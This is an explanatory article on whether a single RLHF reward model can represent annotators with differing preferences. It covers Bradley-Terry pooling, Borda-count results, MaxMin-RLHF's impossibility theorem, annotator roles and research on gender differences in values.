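# Gender and other group differences in human feedback: can one reward model represent everyone?

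## How one reward model is learned from many people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly chatbots, on people's judgements of which output is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as clarity, tact, or knowing when to refuse a request. Annotators, who are usually paid, make these judgements. The developer combines their choices to train a single reward model, a function that scores every response, and then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

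Merging ratings from many annotators works well if the annotators want the same things and their ratings differ only through random error, which averages out. It works less well if women and men, young and old people, or people in different countries want different things from a chatbot. A single score per response may then reflect some people's preferences but not others'.

RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of a longer process called post-training, in which developers also train models on mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the answer. Human preferences still matter for tasks that a program can't check. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists two dominant designs for reward models, the kind described here and a language model that writes out its verdict.

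### Three steps

In an early demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had people compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts, in three steps that are still the standard way to explain the method.

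Training a reward model begins with comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues asked annotators to chat with a model and choose between two replies at every turn (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Those annotators also marked how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as wins and losses of equal weight.

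To make the reward model, the developers then take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They train this model until the responses people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

Finally, the chatbot writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. This stage uses no human labels, and Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts. If the reward model's scores don't reflect what some group of people wants, the error shapes the chatbot throughout the run.

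A reward model can learn mostly from a very small group of people. At one point in the Anthropic project, roughly 20 annotators had produced about 80 per cent of the data.

### A formula with no place for the annotator

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The model then assumes

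P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 per cent.

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the choices. For one comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r(prompt, chosen) − r(prompt, rejected)).

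If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the model to reverse the order. The developer averages the loss over all comparisons and looks for the scores that make this average smallest.

Only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response enter the formula. It has no term for the person who chose. Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 60 choose A. The average loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals 0.6, which means a score gap of about 0.41. That answer is the same if 60 women all chose A and 40 men all chose B, or if 100 people with identical tastes found the choice close and split by chance. The result of merging everyone's comparisons in this way is the pooled reward. (With many responses in play, a population of mixed tastes can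 break the Bradley-Terry assumption altogether, which takes a proof.)

In practice, a reward model may not learn even the small gap of 0.41, which would at least show that opinion was split. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair. When they trained on the majority's choice, the model gave its favoured response an average win probability of 79 per cent on pairs where annotators agreed and 80 per cent on pairs where they diverged. Training on every individual choice lowered these figures to 67 and 66 per cent, but they were still nearly the same for both kinds of pair.

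### Agreement in the early datasets

The pooled reward hides disagreement between people. Most published rates of that disagreement come from the method's first years, and they were measured between different pairs of people on different tasks.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time when picking the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Later studies used choices between two texts, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 73 per cent of summaries and with their annotators on 77 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. The lowest well-known figure for two texts, 63 per cent, comes from Bai and colleagues. It is the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators,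 though later papers, including *Diffusion Reward Models*, quote it as agreement among annotators.

Part of the spread reflects how the teams ran their projects. Stiennon and colleagues trained annotators to match the researchers' judgements, and Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants partly on agreement with researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75 per cent. Bai and colleagues did neither and let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. But screening cannot be the whole explanation, because a second set of InstructGPT annotators, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other more often than the screened set did, at 77.3 per cent.

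Somewhat later work found similar rates of agreement. *HREF* (2024) collected four judgements on each of 1,752 pairs and found agreement between 59.5 and 74.3 per cent, depending on the type of task. These figures are historical and don't establish the rate for the systems of 2026. Bai and colleagues expected the best response to become harder to identify as quality rises. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders can't look up a current rate.

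It is also hard to tell from an agreement rate why people disagree. If everyone shares one taste but chooses wrongly by mistake in 16 per cent of comparisons, two people agree about 73 per cent of the time. Two people drawn at random agree just as often if nobody makes mistakes but 16 per cent of people always prefer the opposite of what the rest prefer. More data solves the problem in the first population, but in the second it makes the reward model a more precise estimate of the majority's taste.

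### Where disagreement comes from

Some of the disagreement between people certainly comes from slips. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips in their model by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the better clip is. They did not measure this figure.

Vague prompts also cause annotators to disagree. In one example from the data Zhang and colleagues examined, a user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server in the first person and the other imitates its command line, and both are reasonable readings of the prompt. The researchers read samples of response pairs on which annotators had disagreed, and attributed 20 per cent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22 per cent in a second dataset, HelpSteer2, to underspecified prompts. Length and level of detail were a more common cause, at 38 and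 44 per cent (a disagreement can have several causes).

Annotators also differ in what they know. A person who spots a false statement will reject a response that looks excellent to someone else. Bai and colleagues did not expect their annotators to do much fact-checking, and found that the annotators often preferred responses with broken web links.

People also differ in their values, including how they weigh one good thing against another. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed on 69 per cent of pairs for helpfulness and 66.5 per cent for safety. When they had to give one overall preference, agreement fell to 61.7 per cent. A plausible explanation is that people who see the same strengths and weaknesses in a response still trade them off differently, though a single overall question may also just be vaguer.

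Zhang and colleagues conclude that most divergence reflects individual taste rather than error. Their evidence supports this only in part, because they classified the texts people disagreed about without going back to the annotators. A disagreement over length might come from one annotator who always likes short answers and another who always likes long ones, or from two annotators whose choices would change if they were asked again. Only the first case is preference heterogeneity, meaning stable differences between people in which responses they prefer.

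### Averages, clusters and wrong rankings

Claims that "groups differ" in their feedback run together three questions that need separate evidence:

- Do group averages differ? Women's average rating of some response, say, might be higher than men's.
- Do people fall into distinct clusters, with few in between?
- Does a shared reward rank responses wrongly for some group, so that the chatbot learns to prefer what that group likes less?

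The answer to the first question can be yes while the answer to the last is no. The two tables below show invented ratings from two groups of people, who score the same three responses from 1 to 7.

| Level shift | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 6 | 5 |
| Response B | 4 | 3 |
| Response C | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 3 |

Group 2 is stricter throughout, but both groups rank A first, B second and C last. This kind of difference, a level shift, doesn't change the choices the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Those depend only on the gaps between scores, which stay the same when the same amount is added to every score, so one reward model can fit both groups perfectly.

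| Order reversal | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 6 | 4 |
| Response B | 4 | 6 |
| Response C | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |

Here the groups' overall averages are identical, so a study that compared only those would find no difference. But Group 1 prefers A and Group 2 prefers B, an order reversal that means no single ranking suits both groups. If Group 1 makes up 60 per cent of the annotators, the merged average is 5.2 for A and 4.8 for B, so a system trained on it would learn to favour A, which Group 2 likes less.

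Level shifts can distort the ranking when developers train a reward model to predict the ratings themselves instead of the choices, as some do. If strict annotators happen to rate one set of responses and lenient annotators another, the model may score the first set lower partly because its annotators were stricter.

### Variation between groups and within them

Even when two groups really do rank responses in opposite orders, a person's group may be a weak guide to what that person prefers. For any pair of responses A and B, a person's margin is how much more they like A than B, and it is negative if they prefer B. The variance of these margins across the population is exactly the sum of between-group variation, which is the spread of the group averages, and within-group variation, which is the spread that remains among members of the same group.

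Imagine two groups of equal size with average margins of +0.2 and −0.2, where individuals in each group vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The variance is 0.04 between groups and 1 within them, so group membership accounts for about 4 per cent of the total. About 58 per cent of Group 1 prefer A and the same share of Group 2 prefer B, so one shared score must go against the majority of one group. But the two bell curves overlap too much to form separate clusters, and guessing a person's choice from their group would be wrong 42 per cent of the time.

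Preferences can also split into two sharp clusters without any gender difference. This happens if half the women and half the men want terse answers while the rest want long ones. A single reward would then fit many people poorly, but it would affect women and men equally.

To test whether one reward model generalises across people, Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five sets, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent, against 72.4 per cent for annotators whose choices were in the training data. The small drop suggests that the model generalises well within this team of contractors. But the researchers report no demographic basis for the five sets, and if each set contained the same mix of groups, the sets would look alike even if the groups differed greatly.

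Most studies of feedback use self-reported gender and have few non-binary participants, so the "gender differences" they report are nearly always between women and men. Ouyang and colleagues' survey of their annotators had 19 respondents, and the 5.6 per cent who identified as "nonbinary / other" amount to one person. Even with ten such participants, an estimate of the share who prefer one response to another would be uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way.

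## What the mathematics says about one reward for a divided population

A single reward can reproduce any split of opinion between two responses. It can fail with three, because the score gap between the first and third must equal the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the second and third.

### Why mixed groups rarely fit one reward

The log-odds of response a over response b are the logarithm of the ratio of a's chance of winning the comparison to its chance of losing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they equal the difference in reward, r(a) − r(b). The log-odds of a over b and of b over c must therefore add up to the log-odds of a over c.

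Suppose half of a population values three responses, a, b and c, at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half has no preference and chooses at random. Each half fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly on its own. Merging their comparisons gives these figures:

| Comparison | First half | Indifferent half | Pooled win rate | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| b over c | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
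| a over c | 98.2% | 50% | 74.1% | 1.05 |

With one reward, the last figure would have to be 1.60. It is 1.05, so no three scores can reproduce all three win rates. The mismatch arises because merging the two halves averages their probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The second half chooses at random, so the pooled win rate of a over c stays below 75 per cent however strongly the first half prefers a.

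In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that when each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, the combined population sometimes fits no single Bradley-Terry model. Their proof uses the fact that, with one reward, the product of the probabilities that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a must equal the product of the probabilities that b beats a, c beats b and a beats c. For two groups of equal size that score a, b and c at (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4), the two products are about 0.048 and 0.049. This small difference rules out a single reward, even though both groups rank the responses in the same order.

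The proposition applies to some mixtures, but one reward can fit others, such as two groups that differ only in that one scores every response higher by the same amount. A good fit doesn't show that people agree, because one reward also fits a population made up of two equal halves whose scores are exact opposites. Every comparison then splits 50:50, and a reward that gives all responses the same score predicts this perfectly.

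A bad fit doesn't show that the groups conflict either. In the example with the indifferent half, the best-fitting scores are 0.63 apart and rank a first, b second and c last. Nobody in that population has reason to dislike this ranking. The scores only misstate how lopsided the choices are, predicting that a beats c 78 per cent of the time instead of 74.

### When the less valued response wins

The consequences are worse when groups disagree about the order. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer X to Y by 2 units, so that each of them chooses X 88.1 per cent of the time. The other 40 per cent prefer Y by 4 units and choose X only 1.8 per cent of the time. Then

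X's share of comparisons won = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

average value of X minus average value of Y = 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

X wins 53.6 per cent of comparisons, so the pooled reward ranks it above Y, even though Y has the higher average value. Strong feelings have little extra effect on the result, because doubling a person's preference from 2 units to 4 raises the chance that they choose their favourite by only 10 percentage points.

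Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help. If everyone preferred X by 0.14 units, X would also win 53.6 per cent of comparisons, and the average value would favour X. The two populations would produce datasets that look the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank responses by average value from anonymous comparisons. A later section covers what extra data would be enough.

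### The pooled reward follows the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that in RLHF the pooled reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from a voting rule, rather than by their average value. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

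Shirali and colleagues, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, both give short proofs that the reward model ranks responses by their average win rate. The proofs assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. When no small change to any score lowers the loss, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the response with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation, which is much older than RLHF, to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

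Borda counts favour broad acceptability over intense support. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries of different lengths and three equally large groups. The first group values short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, the second at 4, 1 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Yet medium summaries have the highest Borda count, because they win 50.3 per cent of comparisons against either alternative.

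The pooled reward also depends on which responses the developer included. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer X to Y, 40 per cent prefer Y to X, and nobody makes mistakes. With only those two responses, X ranks first. Now add Z, a reworded copy of Y that everyone finds slightly worse. X beats both Y and Z 60 to 40, for an average win rate of 60 per cent. Y wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with X and all of its comparisons with Z, for an average of 70 per cent. If each pair is equally common in the data, the pooled reward now ranks Y first even though most people prefer X, so pooling is not simple majority rule.

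This problem matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer must then decide how similar two responses have to be to count as near-copies.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often the choice of alternatives matters with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by party leaning and estimated each group's scores from its answers. Changing how often each answer option appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions (20 per cent) and the top choice in 136.

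In one of these questions, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle, from A ("very likely") to D ("not at all likely"). With all options equally common, the Borda count put C first, although every group ranked it second or third. Average value put D first. These examples use real political groups, but the answers concern people's own lives and opinions, so we can't infer from them how often the same thing happens with chatbot responses.

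Two common variations on the method still have to combine preferences. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks a response by how many other responses it beats, regardless of the margin. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO leads to the Borda ranking too.

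### When mixed data still fits one reward

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition for a set of comparisons to fit one reward. It must be possible to assign every response a single positive number h, such that for every pair in the data

(times y beat y′) / (times y′ beat y) = h(y) / h(y′).

The score is then the logarithm of h. This is the adding-up rule for log-odds in another form. In the first example, wins split 69.0 to 31.0 per cent in each of the two neighbouring comparisons, so h would have to fall by a factor of 2.23 from a to b and again from b to c. The ratio of wins between a and c would then be 4.97, but it is actually 2.86.

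Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of building data that always meets the condition. For each prompt, the developer draws the winning response from one source and, independently, the losing response from another. For example, a developer might label every output of a strong model as the winner and every output of a weak model as the loser. Data built this way always fits a single reward, so the fit is not evidence of whether people would agree with the labels.

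When the condition fails, training finds the scores whose predicted win rates come closest to the real ones. Closeness here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. The best scores in the first example were 0.63 apart because that gap spread the error over the three comparisons.

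Actual reward models can't score each response independently. The same internal weights produce all the scores, so fitting one comparison can disturb another. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, in some populations, training a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features ranks one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first. The Borda result therefore describes the target of training, which a particular reward model may not reach.

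### MaxMin-RLHF and its impossibility theorem

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derived a lower bound on how much a group loses, which none of the results above provides. They called the bound an impossibility result.

The analysis divides the population into groups, and group u supplies a share η(u) of the feedback. The "diversity" between two groups is the total variation distance between their choices. For one pair of responses, A and B, this is the difference between the shares of each group that choose A. If 80 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another choose A, the diversity is 0.5.

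Suppose the first of these groups supplies 80 per cent of the feedback. The pooled share who choose A is then 70 per cent, which is 10 points from the larger group and 40 points from the smaller one. Lemma 1 turns this observation into a statement about reward models. It assumes that a score is a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights φ. Then

‖φ* − φᵤ*‖ ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D.

The left side is the distance between the pooled weights, φ*, and the weights that would suit group u alone, φᵤ*. D is the largest possible size of a response's features. ε is the diversity of the groups when there are two, and with more it measures how much further group u is from some reference group than any other group is. The bound grows as group u becomes more unusual or supplies less of the feedback.

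Theorem 1 extends this to the chatbot. The "alignment gap" is the difference between two results, both measured by group u's own reward: the best chatbot for that group, and the chatbot trained on the pooled reward. Both results include the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The theorem states that

alignment gap ≥ λε(1 − η(u)) / (64β²LD²),

where β is the strength of that penalty, and λ and L are constants that depend on the features and the training objective. The proof sketch bounds the gap by a squared distance between rewards, which suggests that ε(1 − η(u)) should be squared too. That would make the guaranteed loss smaller but still positive.

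As an alternative, Chakraborty and colleagues propose to train the chatbot for whichever group is worst off:

choose the chatbot that maximises min over u of (group u's expected reward), minus the drift penalty.

The algorithm first estimates a separate reward for each group. At each training step, it checks which group currently gets the lowest reward and updates the chatbot in that group's favour. It can also try to find the groups, which a later section discusses.

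Chakraborty and colleagues first tested this on film reviews with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They constructed a majority that supplied 80 per cent of the comparisons and preferred positive reviews, and a minority that preferred short ones. A sentiment classifier and a length rule determined the choices. Training on the pooled reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the max-min method produced reviews that were positive and short. This case favours the method because a review can be both. It doesn't show what would happen if one group wanted short reviews and the other long ones.

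In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played annotators with assigned preferences. The researchers trained a shared reward model on different mixtures of two groups and measured how often it predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

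When the two groups were the same size, the shared model worked about equally well for both. When the majority was twice as large, the model did slightly worse than guessing for the minority, and at 10:1 it was wrong about the minority's choices more often than right. This is direct evidence that a shared reward can rank responses wrongly for one group, although the population was deliberately constructed to be divided.

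The final chatbots followed the same pattern. On one pair of simulated groups, the max-min chatbot beat the starting model 57.5 per cent of the time by the majority's standards and 60 per cent by the minority's. The chatbot trained with a pooled reward on the 10:1 mixture beat it 55.1 and 45.1 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was again the judge. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

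### How impossible is it?

The impossibility theorem proves that if a group's preferences differ from the rest, a chatbot trained on the pooled reward will be worse for that group than a chatbot trained for it alone. Despite its name, the theorem doesn't rule out a shared reward that is good enough for a divided population. Almost any compromise has the same drawback, and the max-min chatbot also generally falls short of each group's own optimum.

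A positive gap may not mean that anyone dislikes the result. The half of the population that was indifferent between a, b and c has a reward that gives all responses the same score. The best chatbot under that reward is the starting model, because it incurs no drift penalty. A chatbot trained to favour a does incur a penalty, which counts as a loss for this half in the theorem even though they don't care which response they get.

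The proof also assumes that the pooled reward reproduces the mixed choice probabilities exactly, and Shirali and colleagues show that it often can't. The qualitative conclusion still holds, because if 80 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another choose A, any single prediction must be at least 25 percentage points off for one of them. But without the assumption, the proof doesn't establish that the smaller group bears most of the error, and in the near-copy example the majority lost.

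The theorem assumes a difference between groups. Chakraborty and colleagues cite other research for the claim that people of different gender, age or ethnicity have very different preferences, and their own experiments use groups they constructed. The mathematics would apply equally to women and men, or to people who like long answers and people who like short ones. Whether ε is large, tiny or zero for a real demographic group has to be measured.

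*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses the language of impossibility more broadly. It cites Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF and uses it to support a weaker claim, that no way of combining different preferences is value-neutral. That claim is sound, but it doesn't imply that a shared reward must serve people badly, which depends on how much their preferences differ. The paper also depicts users in separate clusters with the shared reward in the empty space between them, but no theorem about aggregation can show that real users are distributed that way.

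### What a shared reward could aim for

Every shared reward involves a compromise, so a developer has to decide which one to seek. Average value, majority choice and the position of the worst-off group can each favour a different response. The table below adds a third response, Z, to the earlier example with X and Y. The win rates assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that all pairs are equally common.

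| Response | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) | Average value | Value for worse-off group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 1 | 52.8% |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 3 | 50.9% |
| Z | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 46.3% |

The majority prefers X to both Y and Z, but Y has the highest average value and Z is best for the worst-off group. The pooled reward follows the win rates, so it ranks X first and Z last.

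The usual argument for average value is that it reflects how much people care. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90 per cent of people slightly prefer one response, valuing it at 1 and the alternative at 0.5, while 10 per cent find it offensive and value it at −10. That response wins about 56 per cent of comparisons but has a lower average value than the alternative.

Averaging value across people requires a common unit, and the Bradley-Terry model bases that unit on how consistently people choose. Someone who picks Y 98 per cent of the time has a preference of 4 units, whether they care deeply or just find the choice easy. If one group is more consistent than another, averaging gives it more influence, and it isn't obvious that it should.

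A rule that protects the worst-off group also needs a common zero point. Adding 3 to all of Group 2's scores in the table would be a level shift, so it wouldn't change any choices. But Group 2's scores for X, Y and Z would become 4, 8 and 6.5, the lowest values across the groups would be 4, 3 and 3.5, and the rule would select X instead of Z. Shirali and colleagues prove that a rule can avoid this kind of arbitrariness only if it takes a weighted sum of the groups' scores, which excludes max-min. Developers using max-min could set the zero point another way, such as by measuring each group's gain over the starting model. That seems reasonable, but it requires an additional judgement that can't be derived from the comparisons.

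Majority choice doesn't require people's rewards to share a unit or a zero point. But the same people may lose every time, and majority choice can fail to produce a ranking. If one third of people prefer a to b to c, another third prefer b to c to a, and the rest prefer c to a to b, then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. The pooled reward gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a 50:50 split on every pair when the actual split is two to one.

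Halpern and colleagues discuss a method for such cases called Nash learning from human feedback. It replaces the single score with a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. In the worst case, it also loses less average value than ranking by Borda count does. But if one response beats every other by majority vote, it always chooses that response. In the table above it would choose X, as the pooled reward does, so dropping the single score doesn't by itself protect a minority.

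### Three roles for annotators

The appropriate compromise depends partly on why the developer asked annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority. A difference between groups means something different in each role.

Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. If women and men in this role choose differently, at least one group is departing from what the designers want, and the designers can overrule it. Coyne considers worries about an unrepresentative pool misplaced here, since the pool was only supposed to represent the designers.

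Annotators can also provide evidence about something the designers don't know, which is sometimes a matter of fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. In that case, a group difference suggests that some people have missed something, and the smaller group may be right. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given social position are often better placed than outsiders to foresee what will harm them. On this view, a developer needs a wide range of annotators more than a proportional sample, and shouldn't assume the majority's answer is best.

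In other cases the evidence concerns what a community thinks, for example whether repeating offensive words from a popular song is acceptable. The developer then wants to know how opinion is divided. If 60 per cent of people object, a label that records only the majority's answer omits the size of that majority. A proportional sample matters because a pool with too few older people, for example, would misstate the community's view.

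Under the authority model, annotators have a right to decide, whether or not their answer is independently correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". He thinks they have this right only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to give them a say. The small teams of contractors behind the early reward models were not such a sample. This model treats a group difference as a political disagreement, which calls for a fair procedure. Coyne suggests majority rule as a starting point, especially where people who lose one vote have a chance to win others, and says weighting by group may also be justified.

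The meaning of an agreement rate also depends on the annotators' role. High agreement is a sign of quality when annotators are copying the designers or reporting facts, but there is no reason to expect it when they represent a population that disagrees. Removing annotators who disagree with the rest defeats the purpose of recruiting a diverse pool.

Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each kind of question. Designers could decide the chatbot's tone, people with relevant knowledge could judge factual accuracy, and a representative group could decide whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. His case for leaving tone to the designers rests largely on their property rights in the system, and people who find the tone unsuitable may not accept that argument. He leaves open how to weigh the resulting judgements against one another, so a developer who combines them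 into one score per response still has to decide whose preferences to override when they conflict.

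## How much women and men differ in values and preferences generally

The mathematics shows that a pooled reward can fail a group whose preferences differ from the rest, but not how much women's and men's preferences differ. For decades, psychologists and economists have compared women's and men's values, personalities and attitudes to risk. Their studies don't involve chatbots, so they can't settle how much women and men differ in feedback data, but they suggest how large a difference a developer should expect.

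### The standardised difference

Because these studies use many different scales, researchers convert their results to a common unit called the standardised difference, or Cohen's d:

d = (men's average − women's average) / standard deviation within each sex.

The standard deviation measures how much people of the same sex vary. A positive d means that men score higher and a negative d means that women do, but the figures below give only the size of d.

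Suppose women rate the importance of a gentle tone at 4.9 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and men rate it at 4.6. If the standard deviation within each sex is 1, the difference has a size of 0.3. Del Giudice (2022), in *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities*, gives formulas that turn this number into more intuitive ones, on the assumption that both sexes follow bell curves of equal width:

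share of each curve that overlaps the other = 2Φ(−d/2)

chance that a random woman scores higher than a random man = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d = 0.3, the women's and men's distributions overlap by about 88 per cent, and a random woman scores higher than a random man about 58 per cent of the time. The last column of the table below shows how often someone could correctly guess a person's sex from their score.

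| d | Overlap | Random member of the higher group scores higher | Correct guesses of sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 94% | 54% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 58% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 71% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 86% | 77% |
| 2.7 | 18% | 97% | 91% |

Published overlap figures can differ for the same d. At d = 0.2, W. W. Norton's *Methods Used to Study Sex/Gender Similarities and Differences* gives 92 per cent, while other psychologists give 85. The higher figure is the shared area divided by the area under one curve, and the lower is the shared area divided by the total area the two curves cover.

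Researchers often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following the statistician Jacob Cohen. Del Giudice points out that Cohen offered these labels only for planning studies when nothing better was available. A small difference in averages can also produce a large relative difference in how many women and men have extreme scores. In the example above, 4.5 per cent of women and 2.3 per cent of men would score above 6.6.

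### Most measured differences are small

*The Gender Similarities Hypothesis* (Hyde, 2005) compiled 124 values of d from 46 meta-analyses. Thirty per cent were no larger than 0.10, another 48 per cent were between 0.10 and 0.35, and only nine values exceeded 0.65. Del Giudice reports that a similar synthesis by Zell and colleagues (2015) found an average of 0.21.

Some of Hyde's figures concern preferences directly. Women and men differed by 0.12 in how much they valued earnings in a job, 0.05 for challenge and 0.02 for security. They differed by only 0.28 in how much they approached moral questions in terms of care and 0.19 in terms of justice, although the psychologist Carol Gilligan had argued that women favor the first approach and men the second.

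The exceptions include throwing speed (2.18) and tender-mindedness, a personality trait close to sympathy (0.91). They also include attitudes to casual sex (0.81) and physical aggression (about 0.6 in two of the meta-analyses), both of which come up in conversations with chatbots.

Hyde's percentages describe the traits that psychologists chose to study, so we can't conclude from them that women and men agree about 78 per cent of what matters to them. In *The Distance Between Mars and Venus*, Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing (2012) argue that Hyde's hypothesis is too vague to test because nobody has specified which psychological variables should count.

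Differences also vary with the situation. In one meta-analysis that Hyde cites, men helped strangers and others in need more than women did when they knew onlookers were present (d = 0.74). Without onlookers, the difference was 0.02.

### Values and economic preferences

Schwartz and Rubel's *Sex differences in value priorities* (2005), the broadest comparison of values, covered 77,528 people in 127 samples from 70 countries. It compared how important men and women considered ten values as guiding principles. Men gave more weight to power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Women gave more weight to benevolence (the welfare of people close to them) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). Women also gave more weight to security, though less consistently, and the sexes did not differ on tradition or conformity.

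The differences between women's and men's values were small, with a median of 0.15 standard deviations. The largest, for power, was 0.32, which means that differences between women and men account for only about 2.5 per cent of the total variation in how much people value power.

Other characteristics may matter more than gender. *Value priorities and gender* reports that in a national sample from Israel, gender had no effect on any of the ten values, while age, education and ethnicity all had substantial effects. A result from one country can't establish which characteristics matter most in general, but it does show that a team could balance its annotators by gender and still miss a larger source of disagreement, for example by recruiting only young graduates.

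Economists have found that gender differences in preferences also vary between countries. *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality* (Falk and Hermle, 2018) analyses data on 80,000 people in representative samples from 76 countries. It covers patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, positive reciprocity (returning favours) and negative reciprocity (retaliating against unfair treatment). According to the Phys.org report *Study shows gender preferences differ more in countries that are more affluent* (2018), women were on average more altruistic and trusting than men, but less patient and less willing to take risks. They were also more inclined to return favours and less inclined to retaliate.

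The differences were larger in richer countries and in countries with more gender equality. Falk and Hermle suggest that women and men are freer to express different preferences when both have access to resources. Cerioli and Formozov replicated the main results in *More on the Influence of Gender Equality on Gender Differences* (2024) but concluded that several of the original choices of method needed re-examination.

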